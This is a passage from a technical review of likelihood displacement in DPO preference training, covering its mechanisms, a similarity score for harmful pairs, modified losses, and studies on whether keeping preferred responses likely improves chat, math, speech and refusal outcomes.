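| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
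| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The steepest fall in a preferred response's probability was harmless, because Llama-3-8B almost stopped writing "Yes" but wrote the word in lower case or with a space in front instead, which count as different tokens. The probability of "No" fell much less in Gemma-2B, but some of the lost probability went to the opposite answer. The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to the damage. The worst outcomes came from preference pairs with similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

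Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long responses or the fine-tuning stage before DPO. None of these can be necessary, because Razin and colleagues saw the effect in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one prompt with one-token answers, and in models that had skipped the fine-tuning. They also saw it when they replaced DPO with IPO.

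### Why "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No"

The explanation starts from how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the token unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h \rangle$, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

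A DPO step on a pair of single tokens moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. For any token $z$ outside the pair, Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle + c$$

where $c$ is the same for all such tokens. The tokens that gain most are thus the ones whose vectors point along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens. If those two are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the difference can point towards something unrelated or opposite.

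An invented example with two-component vectors shows how this works. The first component measures how negative a word is, so it is higher for "Never" than for "No". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(-1, 1)$. The last column gives the probabilities after training has added this difference to $h$ once.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
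|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.850 | 0.135 |
| Never (dispreferred) | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.100 | 0.864 |

Training has done what the loss rewards by making "No" about 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17 times. But it did so by shifting the model away from negative answers, which raised the probability of "Yes" the most. The example keeps the token vectors fixed, whereas in real training they also change. That change tends to raise the preferred token's probability, so whether the probability rises or falls overall depends on which effect is stronger.

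### A score for finding harmful pairs

Longer responses involve a hidden embedding at every token. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces while reading the preferred response, one for each token it has to predict, and let $b$ be the same sum for the dispreferred response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle a, b \rangle - \|a\|^2$$

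A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The formula has the same form as the condition on gradients, with sums of hidden embeddings in place of $g_w$ and $g_l$. It approximates an exact expression that multiplies each pair of embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The formula sets all the coefficients to 1 because most were positive in practice.

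To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. For every model, the likelihood of preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings alone predicted the falls.

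The score may work partly because it reflects response length. Inner products between hidden embeddings are nearly always positive (over 99% of the time for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer dispreferred responses. Neither of the alternative measures was a plain difference in length, so the comparison doesn't show how much the embeddings add beyond length.

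### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The clearest harm came when Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses. When both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred one.

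After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". It pushes down one refusal to favour another, and the lost probability can go to compliance. How the reward model ranked refusals does not explain the result, since choosing the preferred response at random when both were of the same type had similar effects. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset.

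They then compared two remedies. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the score for length. The other kept all the data and added a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

Both the supervised term and filtering prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. This makes sense because the supervised term raises the likelihood of one particular refusal while the DPO term still lowers the likelihood of a similar one, and filtering removes that conflict.

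However, filtering meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The low-scoring pairs mostly combined one refusal with one non-refusal, so for this task a developer might get much of the benefit by using the judge's labels to select such pairs. A similarity score would be more useful where responses don't fall into two obvious types. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves general chat models.

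The supervised term has its own difficulty, which Cho and colleagues describe. In the combined loss, the strength of the upward push on the preferred response is

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha$$

The DPO part is never more than $\beta$ and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised part is always at least ten times as strong. In their example with starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, only a weight of 1 worked well. A weight of 0.1 or less left DPO's behaviour almost unchanged, and a weight of 10 made the loss pull the model far from the reference.

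### Why some decline is normal after fine-tuning

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that developers should expect preferred responses to become less likely. Their argument rests on an identity that holds for any trained model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big) \le 0$$

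The left side is the average change in log-likelihood over responses sampled from the reference model. Any change to the model, even an improvement, makes this average negative. Developers often build the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. If that model now writes responses just like them, the preferred responses are typical reference samples, so their average log-likelihood must fall when the model changes.

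In the earlier example with four responses, the ideal solution with $\beta = 1$ raises the log-likelihood of each of the two good responses by 0.2. The average log-likelihood over reference samples still falls by 0.05, because the declines for the mediocre and useless responses outweigh these gains. The average can therefore fall even when training works perfectly.

The argument is weaker when the reference model does not match the preferred responses. If those responses follow a distribution $q$, their average change is

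$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is positive whenever training brings the model closer to $q$ than the reference model was. Fine-tuning rarely matches $q$ exactly, so a decline is likely but not inevitable. The identity also can't explain the size of a particular decline, which depends on how far the model moves.

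An experiment on summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model supports the argument. When Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the model before DPO, the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses fell relative to the reference model. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the likelihoods showed little overall trend, and preferred responses stayed more likely than under the reference model. Fine-tuning isn't necessary for displacement, since the one-token experiments found it without fine-tuning, but it seems to make displacement more common.

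### Probability moving to the top output

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, propose a different mechanism. They tracked a range of responses similar to the preferred or dispreferred one during off-policy DPO and found that all of them became less likely. They argue that lowering the probability of an unlikely response shifts probability from other responses to the output that was already most likely.

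The effect follows from how softmax works. Suppose the model chooses among a few outputs with probabilities $\pi_i$, and training takes one step of size $\eta$ to lower the dispreferred one. The scores change by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\, \pi_i \;\text{ for every other output}$$

Every other score rises in proportion to the output's current probability, so the most probable output gains most. After rescaling, outputs with small gains can end up less probable than before. Here are two invented cases with $\eta = 1$:

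| | Most probable output | Preferred | Another output | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispreferred is unlikely: before | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| Dispreferred is unlikely: after | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Dispreferred is likely: before | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.400 |
| Dispreferred is likely: after | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.212 |

When the dispreferred output was already unlikely, lowering its probability freed less than 0.01, but the top output gained 0.09, mostly from outputs that training had not targeted. When the dispreferred output was likely, the gain came from the probability it lost, and the preferred output's probability rose slightly.

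Both responses in an off-policy pair are often unlikely under the model being trained. On-policy responses tend to be more probable, which Ren and Sutherland offer as one reason why on-policy DPO works better. They also found that longer fine-tuning before DPO makes the decline worse, which is expected if it concentrates probability on fewer outputs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing effect strengthens during training. As DPO makes the dispreferred response less likely, each further push down on it has a stronger effect, which would explain why the preferred response's likelihood eventually decays.

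DPO's loss reduces the push on pairs that the model already separates well, but perhaps not enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that handle images and text to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that still receive a disproportionate push although their loss is small. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and proposes changing the optimiser instead of the loss.

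### Where the explanations agree

The calculation in the table leaves out the upward push on the preferred output. That push adds $\eta$ to the preferred output's score and subtracts $\eta\,\pi_i$ from every score, and the subtraction exactly cancels the side effects of the downward push. With both pushes, the preferred output in the unlikely case would rise from 0.10 to 0.23. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the preferred response never becomes less likely if responses have one token and the hidden embedding stays fixed. Squeezing therefore can't cause displacement in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland proved that squeezing exists.

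This effect may still contribute in longer responses. Once the preferred and rejected responses diverge, the upward push is conditioned on the beginning of the preferred response and the downward push on the beginning of the rejected one, so they no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in this case and leave a detailed analysis for later.

Two results from Razin and colleagues are hard to explain by squeezing alone. In their one-token experiments, the preferred token started with an average probability of at least 0.65, so it was usually the top output and should have gained probability under squeezing, but it lost probability instead. In their refusal experiments, the preference pairs were on-policy, which should have limited squeezing, yet the preferred refusals still lost probability.

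Still, Ren and Sutherland say that the two accounts' conclusions align well. Both attribute the decline to the downward push on the dispreferred response and its effects on other outputs, but they emphasise different halves of the condition on gradients. Similar responses tend to have gradients that point the same way, and a long or improbable dispreferred response tends to have a larger gradient. The likelihood of the preferred response falls only when both conditions hold strongly enough.

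The argument from fine-tuning concerns the average result that training has to produce, so it can be true alongside either mechanism. It implies that developers should not treat every decline in likelihood as a fault. The two mechanisms help to identify pairs for which the decline is large or the probability shifts to harmful responses.

### Losses that limit the fall

If the downward push on the dispreferred response is lowering the preferred one's likelihood, a developer can weaken that push. Yang and colleagues multiply the dispreferred response's term in the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 1. In the example with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, a factor of 0.45 changes the preferred response's log-likelihood by +0.1 instead of −1 and the dispreferred one's by −0.25 instead of −3. Both now move in the intended direction, but the margin grows by only 0.35 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues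 prove that the method involves this trade-off whenever the gradients are similar enough, and they recommend a factor close to 1.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, keep the factor at 1 during training until the margin reaches a target that depends on the responses' lengths, then shrink it towards 0. They designed this method for models that describe images. In that setting, both responses often name the same objects correctly, so pushing down the dispreferred response also pushes down those correct words. In their tests on InternVL3 models, the preferred responses kept their likelihood. *MaPPO* (2025) also softens the downward push, using prior knowledge about the responses.

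Cho and colleagues instead limit how much the loss can gain from the dispreferred response. They replace its probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Even if the model stops writing the dispreferred response altogether, the mixture stays at or above $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting value. The loss can therefore improve only if the preferred response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ times its starting probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that probability cannot fall by more than half. This guarantee covers training on a single pair with a loss that falls at every step. With many pairs, the average loss can improve while the loss on one pair gets worse.

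A more general approach changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, write $t = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, and consider losses of the form

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

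where $f$ sets the penalty and $f'$ is its derivative. The KL penalty corresponds to $f(t) = t \log t$, which gives back DPO. They show that the same loss also follows from a different objective, one that applies the penalty only to responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the cheapest place for a dataset response is wherever $f$ is lowest. For DPO that is $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, every response in the dataset ends up with at most 37% of its original probability, including the preferred ones.

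They call a penalty displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at $t = 1$ or above. They choose $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1, and call the resulting loss SquaredPO. SquaredPO works like DPO with $\beta$ divided by $t$ for each response. If a preferred response falls to a tenth of its starting probability, its term counts ten times as much, and the push to raise its probability again becomes stronger.

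When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four epochs, or passes through the data, some preferred responses became less likely in the first epoch. Of these, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in all three later epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen2 model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. Early declines therefore don't always persist at such a high rate under DPO, but they persisted less often under SquaredPO in both settings.

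Part of the difference may come from how quickly each loss becomes small. Both methods used $\beta = 0.01$, a standard value for DPO. If the preferred response's likelihood doesn't change, SquaredPO's loss falls to 0.01 once the dispreferred response is 100 times less probable than at the start, a drop of 4.6 in log-likelihood. DPO needs a drop of about 460 to reach the same loss, so it keeps lowering the dispreferred response's likelihood for much longer. Testing DPO with larger values of $\beta$ would show how much of the improvement comes from the shape of the new penalty.

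SquaredPO also doesn't rule out displacement. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary for preventing it, but they don't prove that it is sufficient. The loss still improves when both responses become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one falls further, and preferred responses did lose some probability in their experiments.

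## Whether higher likelihood of preferred responses gives better outputs

Keeping preferred responses likely is worthwhile only if it leads the model to write better responses. To test this, researchers have trained many models, tracked how likely the preferred responses became, and graded what the models wrote. In general chat, models tended to do best when preferred responses were moderately likely. In mathematics and science, training that raised the likelihood often worked better.

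### Chat quality peaks at a middling likelihood

In the most direct test, Shi and colleagues trained two of Cohere's Command R chat models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each loss. The training data was either UltraFeedback or a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs that included code, tool use and safety. At intervals during training, they measured the average token log-likelihood of preferred responses in held-out data. They also had the model answer 433 prompts and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of another model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trained model's win probability was $\sigma(r_v - r_c)$, where $r_v$ is the reward model's score for the trained model's answer and $r_c$ is its score for the other model's answer.

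For both model sizes, win probability was highest at a moderate likelihood. In the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a quadratic fitted the results with 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model, leaving 43% and 45% less variance unexplained. Comparisons with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two Llama 3 models gave similar results.

A wide gap between the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses didn't reliably indicate better outputs either. In DPO and IPO runs, very large gaps coincided with falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. The best checkpoints also weren't among those that best combined a high likelihood of preferred responses with a low likelihood of dispreferred ones. Response length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with the likelihood of preferred responses was −0.11 for the smaller model and 0.20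 for the larger one, and neither was statistically significant.

These results don't show that likelihood itself affects quality. In a typical DPO run, the likelihood of preferred responses falls as training continues. Win probability could rise early in training and fall once the model has trained for too long. The best checkpoint would then have a middling likelihood even if likelihood had no effect on quality.

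Shi and colleagues came closest to changing likelihood directly by adding a supervised term to DPO, using three values of $\beta$ and four weights for the term. Win probability hardly changed in the settings where the term had little effect on the likelihood of preferred responses, and raising that likelihood did not necessarily improve the outputs. They conclude that developers can use the term to adjust likelihood but can still push it too high.

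### Limits of the judge and the decoding settings

The judge was a private reward model that then ranked first on a public reward-model benchmark. The models did not train against it, so they had little opportunity to learn its weaknesses. But it may favour a style that people don't, and Shi and colleagues did not check the results with human raters. Win probability also levels off when one answer is much better. A lead of 2 reward points gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98, so the measure distinguishes between small leads better than between large ones.

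The decoding settings may matter more. A temperature of 0.5 and a top-p threshold of 0.75 remove most improbable tokens, so some falls in likelihood have no effect on the text. Suppose a model gives a good token a probability of 0.90, and training lowers this to 0.76 by spreading the difference over thousands of poor tokens. The token's log-likelihood falls by 0.17, but with these settings the model writes the good token every time, before and after training. With unmodified sampling, the chance of a poor token would rise from 10% to 24%. The best likelihood for a model could therefore be higher if its developer samples from the full distribution.

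### Factual recall and two warning signs

On factual questions, however, the models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood did better. Shi and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of trivia-style questions with short known answers, using greedy search and scoring each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. The trend was the same when GPT-4o judged the answers, so it wasn't only a matter of phrasing.

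They suggest that a high likelihood goes with better memory for facts, while a slightly lower one makes outputs more varied and helps with unfamiliar prompts. Models with lower likelihoods did write more varied text, and win probability rose with variety early in training. But in some runs, variety kept increasing after win probability started to fall.

To detect when the likelihood has fallen too far, Shi and colleagues propose watching the ten most probable tokens at each step. One warning sign is that their entropy rises and then starts to fall. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two tokens. If the token from the preferred response has a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. Lowering the preferred token to 0.5 raises the entropy to 1 bit. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduces the entropy to 0.29 bits, because the model now puts most of the probability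 on the alternative. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy often started to fall at about the same time as win probability.

The other sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. This happened with the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising but the outputs got worse. The model was giving more probability to tokens outside the top ten, which can lead to faults such as switching language partway through a response.

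Neither sign requires a judge, so a developer can check both easily during training. Like the likelihood results, though, they are limited because they come from runs in which many things changed together.

### A few tokens can cause most of the fall

An average over tokens can't show whether all of a response's tokens became slightly less likely or one became much less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli et al., 2026) examines individual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO on UltraFeedback. Most tokens' log-likelihoods changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the largest drop in each response was typically about 10, which makes that token around 22,000 times less probable.

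They give this as the reason outputs can improve while preferred responses become less likely. Consider a 300-token response in which one token's log-likelihood falls by 10 and each of the other 299 rises by 0.02. The whole response becomes about 56 times less likely, even though all but one of its tokens became more likely. If that token started with a probability of 0.001, the model almost never produced it, so losing it has little effect on samples.

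Im and colleagues trace the outliers to tokens that already had low probability under the model, and argue that these tokens dominate the gradient. Improbable tokens do get larger gradients, but not millions of times larger, so the argument overstates the effect. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and close to 1 for a very improbable one.

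They then add a penalty that keeps the combined likelihood of the two responses near its starting value. Let $\bar{\pi}(y)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. The penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar{\pi}_\theta(y_w) + \bar{\pi}_\theta(y_l)}{\bar{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w) + \bar{\pi}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} \right)^2$$

The penalty is meant to stop probability from shifting to responses outside the dataset. Unlike a supervised term, which always raises the likelihood of the preferred response, it lowers the likelihood of both responses if their combined likelihood has risen too far. It only approximates its stated goal, because adding two geometric means is not the same as adding the probabilities of two whole responses.

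Adding the penalty to DPO kept the likelihood of preferred responses near its original level during training. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.7% to 25.0% for Llama, from 23.7% to 25.5% for Mistral 7B and from 9.0% to 9.9% for OLMo 7B. The paper reports a relative gain of more than 20% for Llama, but the figures in its table give 15%. The method also added length normalisation, but an ablation suggests that the penalty itself contributed to the gains. Adding the penalty to SimPO raised the win rate for OLMo but slightly lowered it for the other two models.

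The improvement complicates the explanation based on outliers. The penalty mainly shrank the extreme falls and left the other token changes mostly the same. If those falls were harmless, preventing them should not have helped. Either the outliers do some damage, or the penalty has a useful effect that these measurements don't capture.

### Speech that improves as its targets become less likely

Text-to-speech models are a useful comparison because many of them are language models that predict units of sound instead of words. Researchers can check the output without judging style or helpfulness, by running it through a speech recogniser and measuring the share of words that are wrong in the transcript.

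Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, to prefer expert speech to their own. The expert speech came from either human recordings or a stronger speech model, Qwen3-TTS. The researchers then measured how much training changed the log-likelihood of a fixed set of expert recordings. The table shows five of the results.

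| Model and expert | Training method | Change in expert log-likelihood per token | Word error rate before | Word error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | DPO | −0.318 | 3.87% | 3.27% |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | APO-zero | +0.152 | 3.87% | 3.32% |
| CosyVoice, human | DPO | −0.348 | 3.87% | 4.59% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | DPO in two stages | +0.102 | 9.50% | 9.50% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | APO-zero | +0.138 | 9.50% | 11.78% |

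APO-zero is related to DPO but treats the two responses separately instead of using only the difference between them. The two-stage version of DPO first trains on targets that begin with expert speech and continue with the model's own output, then on targets that are entirely expert speech.

When Qwen3-TTS supplied the expert speech, DPO and APO-zero improved CosyVoice by nearly the same amount, although DPO lowered the likelihood of that speech and APO-zero raised it. DPO lowered the likelihood of human recordings by a similar amount, but intelligibility got worse with those recordings and improved with the Qwen3-TTS speech. The quality of the expert speech may explain this difference. Before training, the model has to convert expert speech into its own sound units, and this conversion removed most of the human recordings' advantage in intelligibility, while the Qwen3-TTS speech kept its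 advantage.

Changes in likelihood still partly predicted changes in error rate. Vu and colleagues tested 32 combinations of model, expert, loss and training route at $\beta = 0.1$. In four, either the likelihood or the error rate on the main test set did not change. In 21 of the other 28, the error rate fell when expert speech became more likely or rose when it became less likely. On a second test set, this held for 21 of 31. A developer using likelihood alone would therefore have correctly judged whether the error rate rose or fell about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

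Anyone tracking likelihood would have seen a clear sign of trouble in the worst runs. When CosyVoice was trained on human recordings with $\beta$ lowered to 0.01, DPO reduced expert log-likelihood by 3.47 per token and the word error rate rose to 29.8%.

The study doesn't report whether the small differences are statistically significant, and word error rate measures only one aspect of speech. In the first row of the table, an automatic estimate of sound quality also improved, but the voice became slightly less similar to the intended speaker's.

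### Where keeping the likelihood high has helped

Some researchers regard the falling likelihood of preferred responses as a problem to fix. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, states that this decline frequently leads to worse outputs. The best support for this view comes from mathematics and other reasoning problems.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) proposed DPO-Positive in *Smaug*. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

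$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\, m - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

In the earlier example where both log-likelihoods fall, the preferred response's log-likelihood drops by 10 and the margin grows to 28, which gives a DPO loss of 0.06. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 50 and the loss becomes 2.31, higher than the 0.69 at the start of training. The model whose preferred response became more likely still has a loss of 0.06. Making both responses less likely no longer lowers the loss, unless the dispreferred one falls much further.

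In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a supervised term more directly. They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 20 or 30 solutions to each problem, paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, and trained the model on these pairs, both with the term and without it. The table shows accuracy after one round.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
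|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Repeating the process with new solutions from the updated model raised accuracy to 81.6%, 86.7% and 20.8%.

On GSM8K, DPO alone made the preferred solutions less likely, while DPO with the term made them more likely. On the other two benchmarks, DPO alone barely raised the likelihood of preferred responses, so the term can't have helped there by preventing a fall. High likelihood also wasn't enough for high accuracy. Fine-tuning on correct GSM8K solutions made them more likely, but it made incorrect ones almost equally likely, and accuracy stayed well below that of DPO with the term.

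Pang and colleagues divide the supervised term by the length of the response, which makes it much weaker than the version Cho and colleagues criticised. With their settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1, the term's push on the log-likelihood of a 200-token solution is 0.005, compared with 0.05 from DPO at the start of training. The supervised push exceeds DPO's only when the margin passes about 29. The term therefore matters most for pairs that the model already separates well, where DPO has nearly stopped pushing the preferred response up.

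A similar experiment had the opposite result. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained models to solve math problems by writing and running Python code. Adding a supervised term raised the average log-likelihood of preferred solutions from −166 to −126 but lowered accuracy. The paper concludes that the term helps only when the starting model is substantially undertrained. Its models had already been trained on up to 510,000 worked solutions. Before preference training, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 77.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 55.6% for the Llama model that Pang and colleagues used.

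Undertraining may not fully explain why the supervised term helps. When Pang and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on the preferred solutions before running DPO, accuracy on GSM8K was 60.3% without the term and 73.1% with it, so prior fine-tuning did not make the term unnecessary. But they fine-tuned on far less data, and their model may still have had a lot to learn from correct solutions.

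Some recent evidence from general chat also suggests that making preferred responses more likely improves outputs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) focuses on pairs whose two responses the reference model considers about equally likely. Its method makes small random changes to the model and checks whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. The paper reports higher length-adjusted win rates than existing direct alignment methods for models from several families. However, the method also changes which pairs the ordinary loss trains on and how large the updates are, so the gains don't isolate the effect of likelihood.

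### Stable likelihood with a loss of ability

A model can get worse at other tasks even if a supervised term keeps the dataset's preferred responses likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs about company filings, using a length-normalised version of DPO with a supervised term. About 70% of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over versions without the figures and dates. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the models on three tasks that required exact answers.

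| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-likelihood of correct answers, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Writing a structured request to a tool | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Labelling a query with one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

The likelihood of preferred responses was almost the same at the end of training as at the start. At least 96% of the growth in the margin came from dispreferred responses becoming less likely. A developer watching only those two curves would not have known that labelling accuracy had fallen by 30 points. Some errors were invented labels, such as one that combined "total revenues" with a year and quarter.

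The likelihood of correct answers to the test questions was more informative, since larger falls in this likelihood went with larger losses in accuracy. But it was a poor guide to the size of those losses, because its fall for labelling was only 1.4 times its fall for tool requests, while the loss in accuracy was more than eight times as large.

The study did not include a run without the supervised term, so the term may have prevented even greater damage or contributed to it. Yuan suggests that labelling suffered most because a one-label answer is so unlike the long answers that training favoured, but acknowledges that three tasks are too few to test this. Yuan also cites Pollanen (2026), where larger DPO margins were associated with worse logical reasoning, with a correlation of −0.91 across settings of $\beta$.

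### The number of acceptable answers

Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, but a request for advice has many good ones, and raising the likelihood of one can make others that are just as good less likely. This difference could explain why the studies disagree. If so, a supervised term should help more with questions that have a single answer than with open-ended requests.

Im and colleagues' results can be used to test this because they compared DPO with three modified versions on the same models and training data. They used AlpacaEval 2 for open-ended requests and a set of multiple-choice benchmarks for questions with one right answer. The first table shows length-adjusted win rates, and the second shows the change in average benchmark score from the starting model, in points.

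| Win rate on open-ended requests | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with Im and colleagues' penalty | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |

| Change on multiple-choice benchmarks | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
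|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.8 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| DPO with Im and colleagues' penalty | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| DPO with a supervised term | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

On open-ended requests, DPO beat both DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term for all three models. On multiple-choice questions, DPO-Positive beat DPO for all three models, and DPO with a supervised term beat DPO for two. The explanation broadly predicts these results. Shi and colleagues' results also fit it, since a higher likelihood went with better factual recall but not with better chat.

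But DPO-Positive left the win rates of Mistral and OLMo almost unchanged, so it may have preserved benchmark scores mainly by changing the models very little. Llama with the supervised term did far worse than the starting model and ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is below chance and suggests a badly tuned run. Standard versions of these benchmarks also score the model on which listed answer it assigns the highest probability, not on text it writes, so they are only indirect evidence about outputs.

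Other results fit less well. The supervised term lowered accuracy for the mathematics agents, although their problems had a single final answer. Yuan's labelling task had five possible answers, only one of them correct, and accuracy collapsed even though the likelihood of the preferred responses did not fall. This is a weaker objection because none of the training pairs involved labelling. In safety training, a supervised term prevented a drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' models, although there are many acceptable ways to refuse.

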